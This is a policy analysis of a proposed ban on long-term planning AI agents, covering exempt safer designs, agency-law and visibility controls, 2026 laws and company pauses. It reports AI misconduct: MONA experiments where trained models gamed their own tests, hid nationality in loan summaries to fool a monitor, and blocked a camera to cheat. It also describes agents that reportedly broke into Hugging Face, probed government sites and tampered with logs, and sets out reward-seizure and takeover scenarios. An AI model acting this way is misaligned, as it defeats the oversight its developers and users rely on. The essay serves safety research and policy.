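Under the 2024 rule, nobody could build the profit-maximising agent from the earlier examples, but developers could still build a system that copies a good manager, gives advice from inside a sealed room, takes steps that a supervisor approves one at a time, or answers questions without acting. Each design violates at least one assumption of the reward-seizure argument. Cohen spends most of his research time looking for agents that violate its assumptions, "with some success", according to his LawZero staff profile, *Michael Cohen*. LawZero is a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

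### Copying people

An imitation learner for the company would study the records of good managers and, in each situation, take the action one of them would probably have taken. The reward-seizure argument assumes that an agent acts rationally to improve its expected results, which includes experimenting with its own reward. Because an imitator doesn't choose actions by their results, it would tamper with its reward, for example by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera, only if a human manager would.

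Cohen exempts imitators because they act about as competently as the people they copy. He told the Center for AI Policy that he does not expect imitation to lead to "radically superhuman activities", however good it gets.

He concedes that further training might unlock greater abilities, so the exemption makes sense for a model only as long as nobody retrains it.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, were more worried about models that imitate people. People have goals and some people lie, so a model that learns from all kinds of writers also learns to write as a liar would. The wording of a request can bring out a character that wants freedom or self-preservation, and developers can't foresee every wording. They also doubt that imitation limits a model to human ability. The model learns from nearly all written sources instead of one person, can use software to search through far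 more options, and can run as millions of copies that exchange information much faster than people speak or write.

In 2024, Cohen thought that a chain of imitators supervising each other would be like an organisation of humans, and he welcomed this. But an organisation of a million managers who never sleep and share notes instantly could be stronger than any existing firm, even if a person might have made each of its decisions. It would still have no built-in reason to seize a reward, so the exemption answers the reward-seizure argument. It is a much weaker answer to worries about powerful AI in general.

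Imitation has the best practical record of the four designs, since Cohen attributes most of the strength of today's chatbots to it. But an imitator is unlikely to find a strategy that no person would have tried. Companies add reinforcement learning before they sell their models, presumably because they think the imitator alone is a worse product.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a reinforcement learner that has no use for power in the outside world. They call it Boxed Myopic AI. It works in separate episodes:

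1. A human operator enters the room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode at once. The agent receives nothing for any steps that remain.
4. Only then does the door open, and the operator can take the agent's advice outside.

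The agent counts only the rewards of the current episode. It might understand exactly how its advice could change the world, but those rewards are final before the advice leaves the room, so taking over the company would not increase them. The design therefore breaks the assumption that the agent could get more reward through a takeover. A short horizon alone would not do this, because an agent with an internet connection might manage a quick takeover before its episode ended.

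The agent also learns from a human mentor, who chooses the actions for some whole episodes. The mentor does this less often as the agent has less left to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, whatever the task.

The paper also notes a gap in its own reasoning, which is the box-and-camera problem again. The agent's past experience fits equally well with its reward being the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. If the agent suspected it was the stored number, it could try to trick the operator into starting a process that alters the memory once the operator has left the room.

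Their solution is to penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one that tracks events outside. With a strong enough penalty, the agent probably settles on a harmless theory. This assumes that harmful theories always need more memory, and the evidence for that is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use grew with the size of the environment.

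The proof covers only what happens in the limit, after the agent has learned for long enough. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes only informal claims about the period before that. The algorithm would also have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody can run it. When Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that people can build a boxed agent, he presumably meant using the room and the episodes with a more practical algorithm, a system the proof does not cover.

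Boxing the agent in a room makes it slow to use. The company's profit-maximiser could set prices and sign contracts all day. A boxed agent can write a price list, but a person has to carry it out of the room, and the agent learns how customers reacted only when an operator returns for another episode. Cohen accepts that such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency, which would be inconvenient for some uses. It is better suited to valuable questions that don't need quick answers, such as which cancer treatments to investigate.

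People would also have to check the agent's answers. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, so the reward favours correct answers only if the operator can recognise them. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal. That seems too relaxed for some subjects, such as drug safety, where a drug that looks safe to the operator can kill patients even if the agent has no long-term goals.

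The 2024 rule would allow this agent because its horizon is short, even if it ran outside a locked room. A legislature that relies on the safety argument for the boxed design should also require the locked room.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Google DeepMind has tested a related idea on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer gives this score for how useful the action looks for the future, without waiting to see the results.

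If the company's agent emails a supplier on Monday and profits rise by Friday, ordinary training strengthens whatever produced the email, even if the email contained a threat. MONA does so only if the overseer thought on Monday that sending the email was a good idea.

The reward-seizure argument assumes that experimenting with its reward is worthwhile for an agent because what it discovers will bring more reward later. Under MONA, later rewards do not count when an action is scored during training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

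The MONA paper gives the example of an agent that developers train to make money and that discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it would not learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

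The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings and gave both methods the same feedback in each. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It did very well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on the separate set. The researchers ran each method ten times.

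In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Another model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

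The MONA model reached roughly that score. The model with ordinary training scored higher by slanting the tone of its summaries, so that English applicants sounded worse than identical Welsh ones, and it almost never triggered the penalty. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning an applicant's nationality, and the model still hid it, so the penalty may have had little to do with why it learned to use a code.

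The third setting was a simple game on a grid of 16 squares. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated from the published data that the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9 per cent of the time.

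The overseer in that game already knew the ideal strategy, which a company's overseer would not. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that overseer with small models that had to learn what to approve. He saw no cheating in his best run, but the agent did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. His runs lasted at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

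The problem returns when the overseer bases approval on results. When the DeepMind researchers let a frozen model finish the loan task and used the resulting score as the approval, the agent again learned to include nationality in the summaries. An inspector would therefore need to know how the overseer decides what to approve, as well as the time horizon used in training.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that simply prints the expected answers. It also reduces performance. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first thought was a blunder, and a human overseer would probably have marked that move down. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems' mistakes did limited damage. OpenAI's agents have since broken into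 Hugging Face. But the researchers' language-model tasks had only two steps each, so it isn't clear how well MONA would work for agents that run for days.

It is also unclear whether the 2024 rule would allow MONA. The training is short-sighted, but the finished agent could carry out a plan lasting years if the overseer approved of each step. A broad definition covering any training that selects actions for their expected long-term results would close many loopholes, but it would probably ban MONA too, because the overseer's approval is a judgement about long-term results. Legislators could keep MONA legal by exempting training in which the overseer gives every score before seeing the consequences.

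### A system that explains and predicts

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, "Scientist AI", that would not act at all. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose the owners ask whether closing a warehouse would raise next year's profit. The world model might give 70 per cent weight to the theory that customers are moving to online orders, and 30 per cent to the theory that this year's fall in sales was temporary. If closing the warehouse has an 80 per cent chance of raising profit under the first theory and a 20 per cent chance under the second, the overall chance is 62 per cent, and the owners then decide what to do.

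A Scientist AI would try to explain human writing, whereas an imitator learns to continue it. If the training data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the Scientist AI would have to work out why someone wrote it, without assuming it was true. This is meant to avoid the imitator's tendency to take on the character of whoever it is copying, including liars.

The reward-seizure argument does not apply to the basic design because the system does not select actions to increase a reward. Bengio and colleagues want its training objective to be independent of the real-world effects of its answers. They would also have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Otherwise, its forecast of an election could come true by changing the result.

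Bengio and his colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computation, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation gets closer to it. This is attractive because they argue that agents become more dangerous with more computation. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, like the proof for the boxed agent, and real systems would have to approximate it.

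The obvious drawback of a Scientist AI is that someone else has to act. Bengio and colleagues suggest three uses where this is acceptable: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and researching how to build smarter AI safely. The second would make a Scientist AI useful even to companies that keep building agents.

LawZero is now trying to build such a system. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that Bengio founded it in 2025 and that it received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany on 16 September 2026. That would pay for only a few training runs of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $70 million each. The newspaper says LawZero aims to build an advanced AI that is "designed to be trustworthy and safe", but it describes no technical results, so for now the grant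 is better evidence of political interest than of progress on the design.

### Turning them back into agents

Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A company's owners could ask it which action would most increase profit over the next ten years, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run this loop continuously without them. The whole system would choose its actions by their long-term results, which is what the proposed ban would forbid.

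All four designs can become long-term planners, though some are much easier to convert than others.

| Design | Change that would make it a long-term planner | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner | Train it further on scores that cover months of work | Anyone who has the weights and some computing power |
| Boxed myopic agent | Make the episodes much longer and let it act outside the room | Its developer |
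| MONA agent | Credit actions with later rewards, or let the overseer see results first | Its developer |
| Scientist AI | Ask for the best action, carry it out, report back and repeat | Any user whom the developer does not stop |

Running an imitator in a loop does not make it a much better planner, because at each turn it still does roughly what a person would do. On Cohen's view, its long-term plans are therefore about as good as a person's. Running a Scientist AI in a loop can be enough to produce better plans than a person's, because the user asks it what would work best and it may know far more than any person. A Scientist AI could also score an imitator's plans and keep the best, which would combine two exempt systems into a banned one.

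Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical guardrails, security and the law to prevent this. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Small risks could still add up. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, and an agent took 1,000 actions a day that were all close to that limit, the chance of harm would be about 1 per cent a day and 97 per cent over a year. A user who has a copy of the model could also remove the guardrail, so it works best if the developer keeps the weights and sells access.

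A law that counted the loop and the model as one system could treat the person who writes the loop as the builder of a long-term planning agent. It would probably deter companies, which have a lot to lose, much more than individuals.

A converted Scientist AI should still be less dangerous than a reward-seeking agent in one respect. If it works as designed, it has no reason to lie about its plans. Suppose the owners carelessly ask for the plan that produces the highest profit figure in the accounting software. The correct answer may be to rewrite the figure and lock everyone out. If the owners then ask how likely the plan is to lock them out, a reward-seeker has a reason to lie, but the Scientist AI should answer honestly. That honesty doesn't help if the loop runs by itself and nobody asks.

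### Do the exemptions make the ban tolerable or hollow?

The exemptions could make the ban tolerable for some customers. A hospital that wants ideas for new treatments could use a boxed agent or a Scientist AI, if good ones existed, because its doctors would make the final decisions anyway. The exemptions would do much less for a company that wants an agent to run its business unattended. Cohen's interviewer pointed out that businesses will by default build AI without constraints like the sealed room, and the exemptions do not change their incentive to do so.

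Developers already know how to train very capable imitators, while the boxed agent and the Scientist AI are still mostly theory and MONA has worked only on short tasks. In the short run, then, exempting safer designs mainly means exempting imitators. They are also the most awkward design to exempt, because other people can retrain them.

How much this weakens the ban depends on how much ability a model gains from a small amount of retraining. Researchers could measure that by taking a strong model trained only by imitation, giving a team extra computation equal to 1 per cent of what the model's training used, and seeing how much better it gets at long tasks. A large improvement would be a reason to keep the weights of imitation-trained models secret as well. The researchers would have to use models well below the ban's threshold, because the experiment would be illegal above it.

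## A ban compared with lighter controls

Company owners already give power to managers whose thoughts they can't read. Owners control these managers by writing contracts, auditing the accounts and suing those who steal. The developer of the profit-maximising agent could reasonably ask why the same methods wouldn't work for an AI manager. Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has examined that question at length in his own work.

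### Treating an agent like an employee

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency. The first studies what can go wrong when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. The second is the rules that courts have developed for people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt lists the 2024 article among his earlier work, then turns to the agents that companies are already selling. He is sure that these agents will become ubiquitous, but not when.

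Kolt examines four problems, all of which arise in the company example. The agent knows more about the business than its owners do. An instruction to maximise profit doesn't settle whether it is authorised to threaten a supplier. It may put its score ahead of the owners' interests. And it may delegate work to other agents that the owners never chose. Agency law addresses these problems in human managers by imposing duties, such as staying within their authority and telling the principal what matters. But the American legal definition that Kolt cites requires an agent to act "subject to the principal's control", and the reward-seizure argument concerns an agent that is no longer under that control.

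The usual remedies are to design good incentives, monitor the agent and punish breaches. Kolt warns that all three may fail for AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they work at unprecedented speed and scale.

The small model of seizure suggests another reason why penalties fail. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step for honest work over 10,000 steps, and can attempt a 100-step seizure with a 90 per cent chance of success. Honest work is worth 8,000 and seizure 8,910. The owners can punish the agent only if the attempt fails, so to make honesty the better plan they would have to threaten a penalty of more than 9,100, which is more than the agent would earn from honest work over all 10,000 steps. If the chance of success rises to 99 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 180,000.

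Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Liability puts pressure on the company rather than the agent, since a company that must pay for its agent's thefts has good reason to limit what the agent can do. But a company can pay no more than it owns, and no court could recover anything from an agent that had permanently taken control.

Kolt's two positions are compatible if they apply to different systems. Agency law works only when the principal can still give orders, so it suits the many agents that are too weak to escape human control, while the ban is for agents that might escape it.

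### Making agents visible

Kolt also co-wrote a more practical proposal with Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*. By visibility they mean information about where, why, how and by whom people use AI agents. They assess three ways to get it:

- An agent identifier tells the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It covers actions, such as a request to a booking site, as well as text and images.
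- Real-time monitoring analyses what an agent is doing while it does it.
- An activity log keeps a record that people can study later.

One example of a long-horizon agent is one that continually finds and hires the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens applications, holds interviews, decides whom to hire and reviews how its recruits perform. A bias in its judgement could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and might show up only in data from many companies. A safety test before release would probably miss the bias, and couldn't account for the tools and instructions that each customer adds. Logs kept over several years could reveal it.

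The July attack on Hugging Face shows how useful visibility would have been. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Identifiers alone might not have shortened that delay, since an agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to present its own identifier. METR later used logs to reconstruct events, but it also found that many of the agents were interested in tampering with them, so useful logs have to be kept where the agents can't reach them.

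Chan and colleagues do not call for governments to adopt these measures immediately. They worry about privacy and about how much power the measures would give the companies that collect the data. They also point out that nobody has a method for telling when an agent has created another agent, so stopping the first one might leave others running.

Visibility measures would catch agents that misbehave often and carelessly, like the ones in July. They are much weaker against an agent that works honestly for three years while it waits for an opportunity, because its log would be an accurate record of good work.

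### Permission that depends on evidence

The May 2024 *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is stricter. It called for government policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. Developers would have to make a safety case, and from the start of development, outside auditors could examine a model's internals and fine-tune it. Companies would meanwhile make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if a model showed specific dangerous abilities. The paper also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

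Bengio, Hadfield and Russell signed this paper only weeks after they proposed the ban. The two differ mostly in their starting point. The ban would stop anyone from building a capable long-term planner until the law changes, whereas under the May paper governments must be *ready* to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy and halt their development "in response to worrying capabilities". Twenty-five people signed the May paper as a consensus statement and acknowledged that researchers disagree about how extreme risks arise, so it could hardly have been as specific as a proposal by five people.

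Such a trigger works only if someone detects the capability in time. The signatories knew that tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability, so they asked for large safety margins. A regulator who took that seriously would stop developers well before any test found the ability to escape. In practice, that point is close to the 2024 threshold. A regulator under commercial pressure would probably choose a smaller margin, and a ban would leave less room for bargaining.

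### Laws and bills in late 2026

None of the main laws and bills prohibits a system because of its planning horizon. At most, they list long-term planning as a reason to examine a system more closely.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP. Independent experts led the drafting, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with some of the Act's duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

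An appendix to the code lists long-horizon planning among the model capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk, along with the ability to operate autonomously and to evade human oversight. A developer must consider these capabilities in its risk assessment but may still build a model that has them. The glossary also lists AI models as possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

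The code gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If the code had applied to OpenAI's unreleased model in July, the company would have had to send the EU's AI Office a first report by 25 July and a full one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

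California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. They must also report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. That exception makes sense for researchers, but it means developers don't have to report the most common evidence of deception, which comes from such tests.

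New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois law affects long-horizon agents by regulating how employers use AI. House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that discriminates and requires them to tell workers when AI is involved in decisions such as hiring. It would cover the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagine, however far ahead the agent planned.

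In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal come closer to the language of the 2024 proposal. Their definition of artificial superintelligence has three parts, and a system must show all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives.
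2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains.
3. It could potentially modify its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control.

The first part describes how long a system can work, so it is closer to METR's task time horizon than to a planning horizon. More importantly, the bill instructs the Department of Energy to study whether AI systems might become superintelligent and to develop options for government control, including nationalisation, but it doesn't ban anything that meets the definition.

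The binding part of the bill applies to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data and weights on request, and may not release the model otherwise. The minimum fine is $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million a year, which is too much to dismiss as a small expense, as a company might with California's fines. The business agent in the enforcement example would be just above the limit. Its developer could still finish and sell it after taking part in the programme, because the bill doesn't make release depend on the test results.

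MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a foundation for later governance, though MIRI's own draft treaty would go much further. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill's progress, listed no action after the day its sponsors introduced the bill and the Senate sent it to committee.

| Measure | Main test for coverage | Could a developer build the business agent? | Status |
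|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Long-term planner with enough resources to be dangerous | No | Proposal |
| EU AI Act and code | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with risk assessment and mitigation | Act in force, code voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, with a published framework and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models from large developers | Yes, with similar duties | From January 2027 |
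| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training above 10^26 operations | Yes, if it joins the testing programme | In committee |

### What companies stopped voluntarily

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies paused some of their work for short periods, though no law required it. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever it did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (RL) that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and it began to release Astra on 3 September.

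A broader pause followed in late September, after another agent got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This is the closest any company has come to the 2024 proposal, because the pause covered OpenAI's own use of its strongest models as agents as well as the training of new ones. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By November, OpenAI was describing how it trains frontier models without live internet access, which suggests that at least some training had resumed.

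Anthropic's pause was more selective. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network to defend or attack, in which a model practises for reward. Pausing only some environments is closer to regulating by training method than anything OpenAI did, but Anthropic chose them because of their risk, not the length of time over which they reward a model.

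These episodes show that a company can stop dangerous work within days when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that companies would stop for long. In every case the company decided what to pause, for how long and what counted as fixed, and the longest pause with a known end lasted weeks. Pressure to keep up with rivals also limits what a company can promise by itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

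A joint promise could solve that problem, but the one the companies made was weak. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and restricts no kind of AI system, so a signatory could still build the business agent. Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an AFP report, presents the accord as a substitute for the regulation the administration wants to avoid.

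Scientists soon called for stricter controls in an open letter. In October, Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters, put the number of signatories at about 400, from 34 countries, while AFP counted 225 from 21. The signatories, who included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted developers to keep AI models that can carry out cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks at first, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. These measures would make testing safer, but they don't address what an agent may do once its developer connects it.

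### The price of a ban

The case against a ban starts with the useful products it would block. Kolt describes agents that could manage a whole sales pipeline, try out new products with little human help and negotiate health insurance. Companies are racing to sell such agents because buyers want to delegate long jobs, and a model that needs new instructions every ten minutes saves much less labour. Products built on capable long-term planners hardly existed when the 2024 proposal appeared, but the same rule would now stop the industry's main line of development. The exemptions would preserve some of the value, but only for customers willing to have a person approve or carry out the work.

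Critics also call the danger speculative. According to the May 2024 paper, researchers had seen AI systems take control of their reward channels "only in theory or lab experiments". In February 2026 Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", referring to signs of deception, cheating and awareness of tests. The July attack then showed cheating outside the laboratory. The general claim that agents will act against instructions and harm outsiders can therefore no longer fairly be called speculative. The criticism still applies to the specific claim behind the ban, because nobody has seen an agent secure its reward for years ahead.

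The best-developed alternative view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think people can keep control with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, limited access rights and fail-safes. They argue that a system that pursued its goals destructively would do so in minor uses before anyone trusted it with major ones. They prefer policies that make society resilient to harm, and think that trying to restrict access to the technology would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

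LeCun interprets the summer's incidents similarly. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that he did not sign the October letter and attributes the incidents to engineering failures, not existential risk.

This view explains the July attack fairly well. The agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had put them in charge of a business, and the remedies were mostly ordinary, such as better isolation and monitoring. Lighter rules would have helped, whereas a ban might not even have applied. A 30-day limit, for example, would have made OpenAI's model illegal only if its training rewarded results over a longer period.

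Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about minor uses is less convincing against the agent Cohen describes, because that agent would have a good record in minor uses too. The main factual disagreement between the two sides is whether such agents will exist.

Suppose a ban would deprive society of these agents' benefits for *N* years. Suppose also that building them now carries a probability *q* of a permanent catastrophe as bad as losing *H* years of those benefits, and that the ban would remove a share *s* of that risk. By this rough calculation, the ban is worthwhile if *sqH* is greater than *N*.

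| Length of ban (*N*) | Size of the loss (*H*) | Share of risk removed (*s*) | Ban is worthwhile if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 years | 100% | 10% |
| 10 years | 100 years | 50% | 20% |
| 10 years | 1,000 years | 50% | 2% |
| 10 years | 1,000 years | 5% | 20% |

The third row shows why irreversibility matters so much to the argument. People who think a loss of control would end human self-government, or human life, will choose a very large *H*, and even a small *q* will then justify a ban. The last row shows how a ban can still fail. If other countries build the agents anyway, the ban removes little risk, and citizens of the country that imposed it still lose the benefits.

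The share *s* also depends on what researchers achieve during the ban. If they learn nothing more about safe designs, the ban only postpones the danger. Supporters of lighter controls can argue that people learn to make agents safe by building them and watching them fail. Cohen can reply that this works only when someone is still able to learn from the failure. Each argument is right about some failures, which is a reason to study weaker planners closely while banning the strongest. The 2024 rule would allow this because it doesn't restrict planners below the threshold.

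### Bengio's changing requests

Bengio has signed or made most of the proposals above. He has long attributed the danger to agency. "All of these scenarios come because we build machines that are agents," he said, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI*. But after co-writing the call for a ban in 2024, he helped draft an EU code that lets companies build such machines if they manage the risks. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* describes another modest request, for independent third parties to scrutinise companies' safety methods.

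In January 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Bengio's research at LawZero had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". He was unusually hopeful about a technical solution, but his optimism about the companies did not last through the summer.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September), Bengio blamed the summer's incidents on how companies train their models, for much the same reasons he and his colleagues gave in 2025. He expects the misbehaviour to get worse as capabilities grow unless developers change their training principles. He also thinks reward-seeking leads agents to cooperate whenever their goals overlap. That could explain why OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries in July, but it doesn't easily explain why some of them ruined their own scores to do it.

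This diagnosis is close to the 2024 argument, but the remedies he then proposed are different. BOL News reports that he called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, and that some social media users doubted whether governments could monitor training well enough to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet, so by their account the ban would not stop anything they do today. Its effect would depend largely on how a law defined "meaningful" human oversight for a company whose models already do a large part of the work.

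Others made related requests in the same weeks. More than 27 heads of state and government signed a call for AI to remain under human control. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other civil society groups, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. It objected that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and proposed a common threshold that independent experts could verify. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

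A ban on self-improvement and a ban on long-term planners would overlap only partly. An AI research agent trained on months of results and then left to build its own successor would violate both. The business agent would violate only the 2024 rule, because it runs a company and does no AI research. A large group of short-lived coding agents that improved the next model without human direction might violate only the ban on self-improvement. Bengio's reported demand is therefore narrower than the 2024 rule in one respect, and it would leave the original problem of reward seizure unsolved in ordinary commercial agents.

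Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September was much broader. He asked for licences like those governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. Insurance could lead insurers to examine a developer's methods before anything goes wrong. It would work well for the theft of a company's records but badly for a permanent loss of control, which no insurer could pay for.

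Bengio went further again later that autumn, when he said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the urgent task was to stop the advance towards more capable systems that people might not be able to control. He said the problem was the computing power that companies use to train their next generation of models. He now expects things to go wrong sooner than he did before the Hugging Face attack, and LawZero has shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect earlier.

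He compared today's training to rewarding drivers for arriving quickly while placing speed detectors along the road. Drivers learn where the detectors are, and the cleverest might hack them. His research aims to build AI that behaves well everywhere, as if someone were always watching. Until that works, he wants to stop training that the 2024 rule would allow. A halt to training more capable models would stop the business agent's developer before pretraining began, whatever it planned to do afterward.
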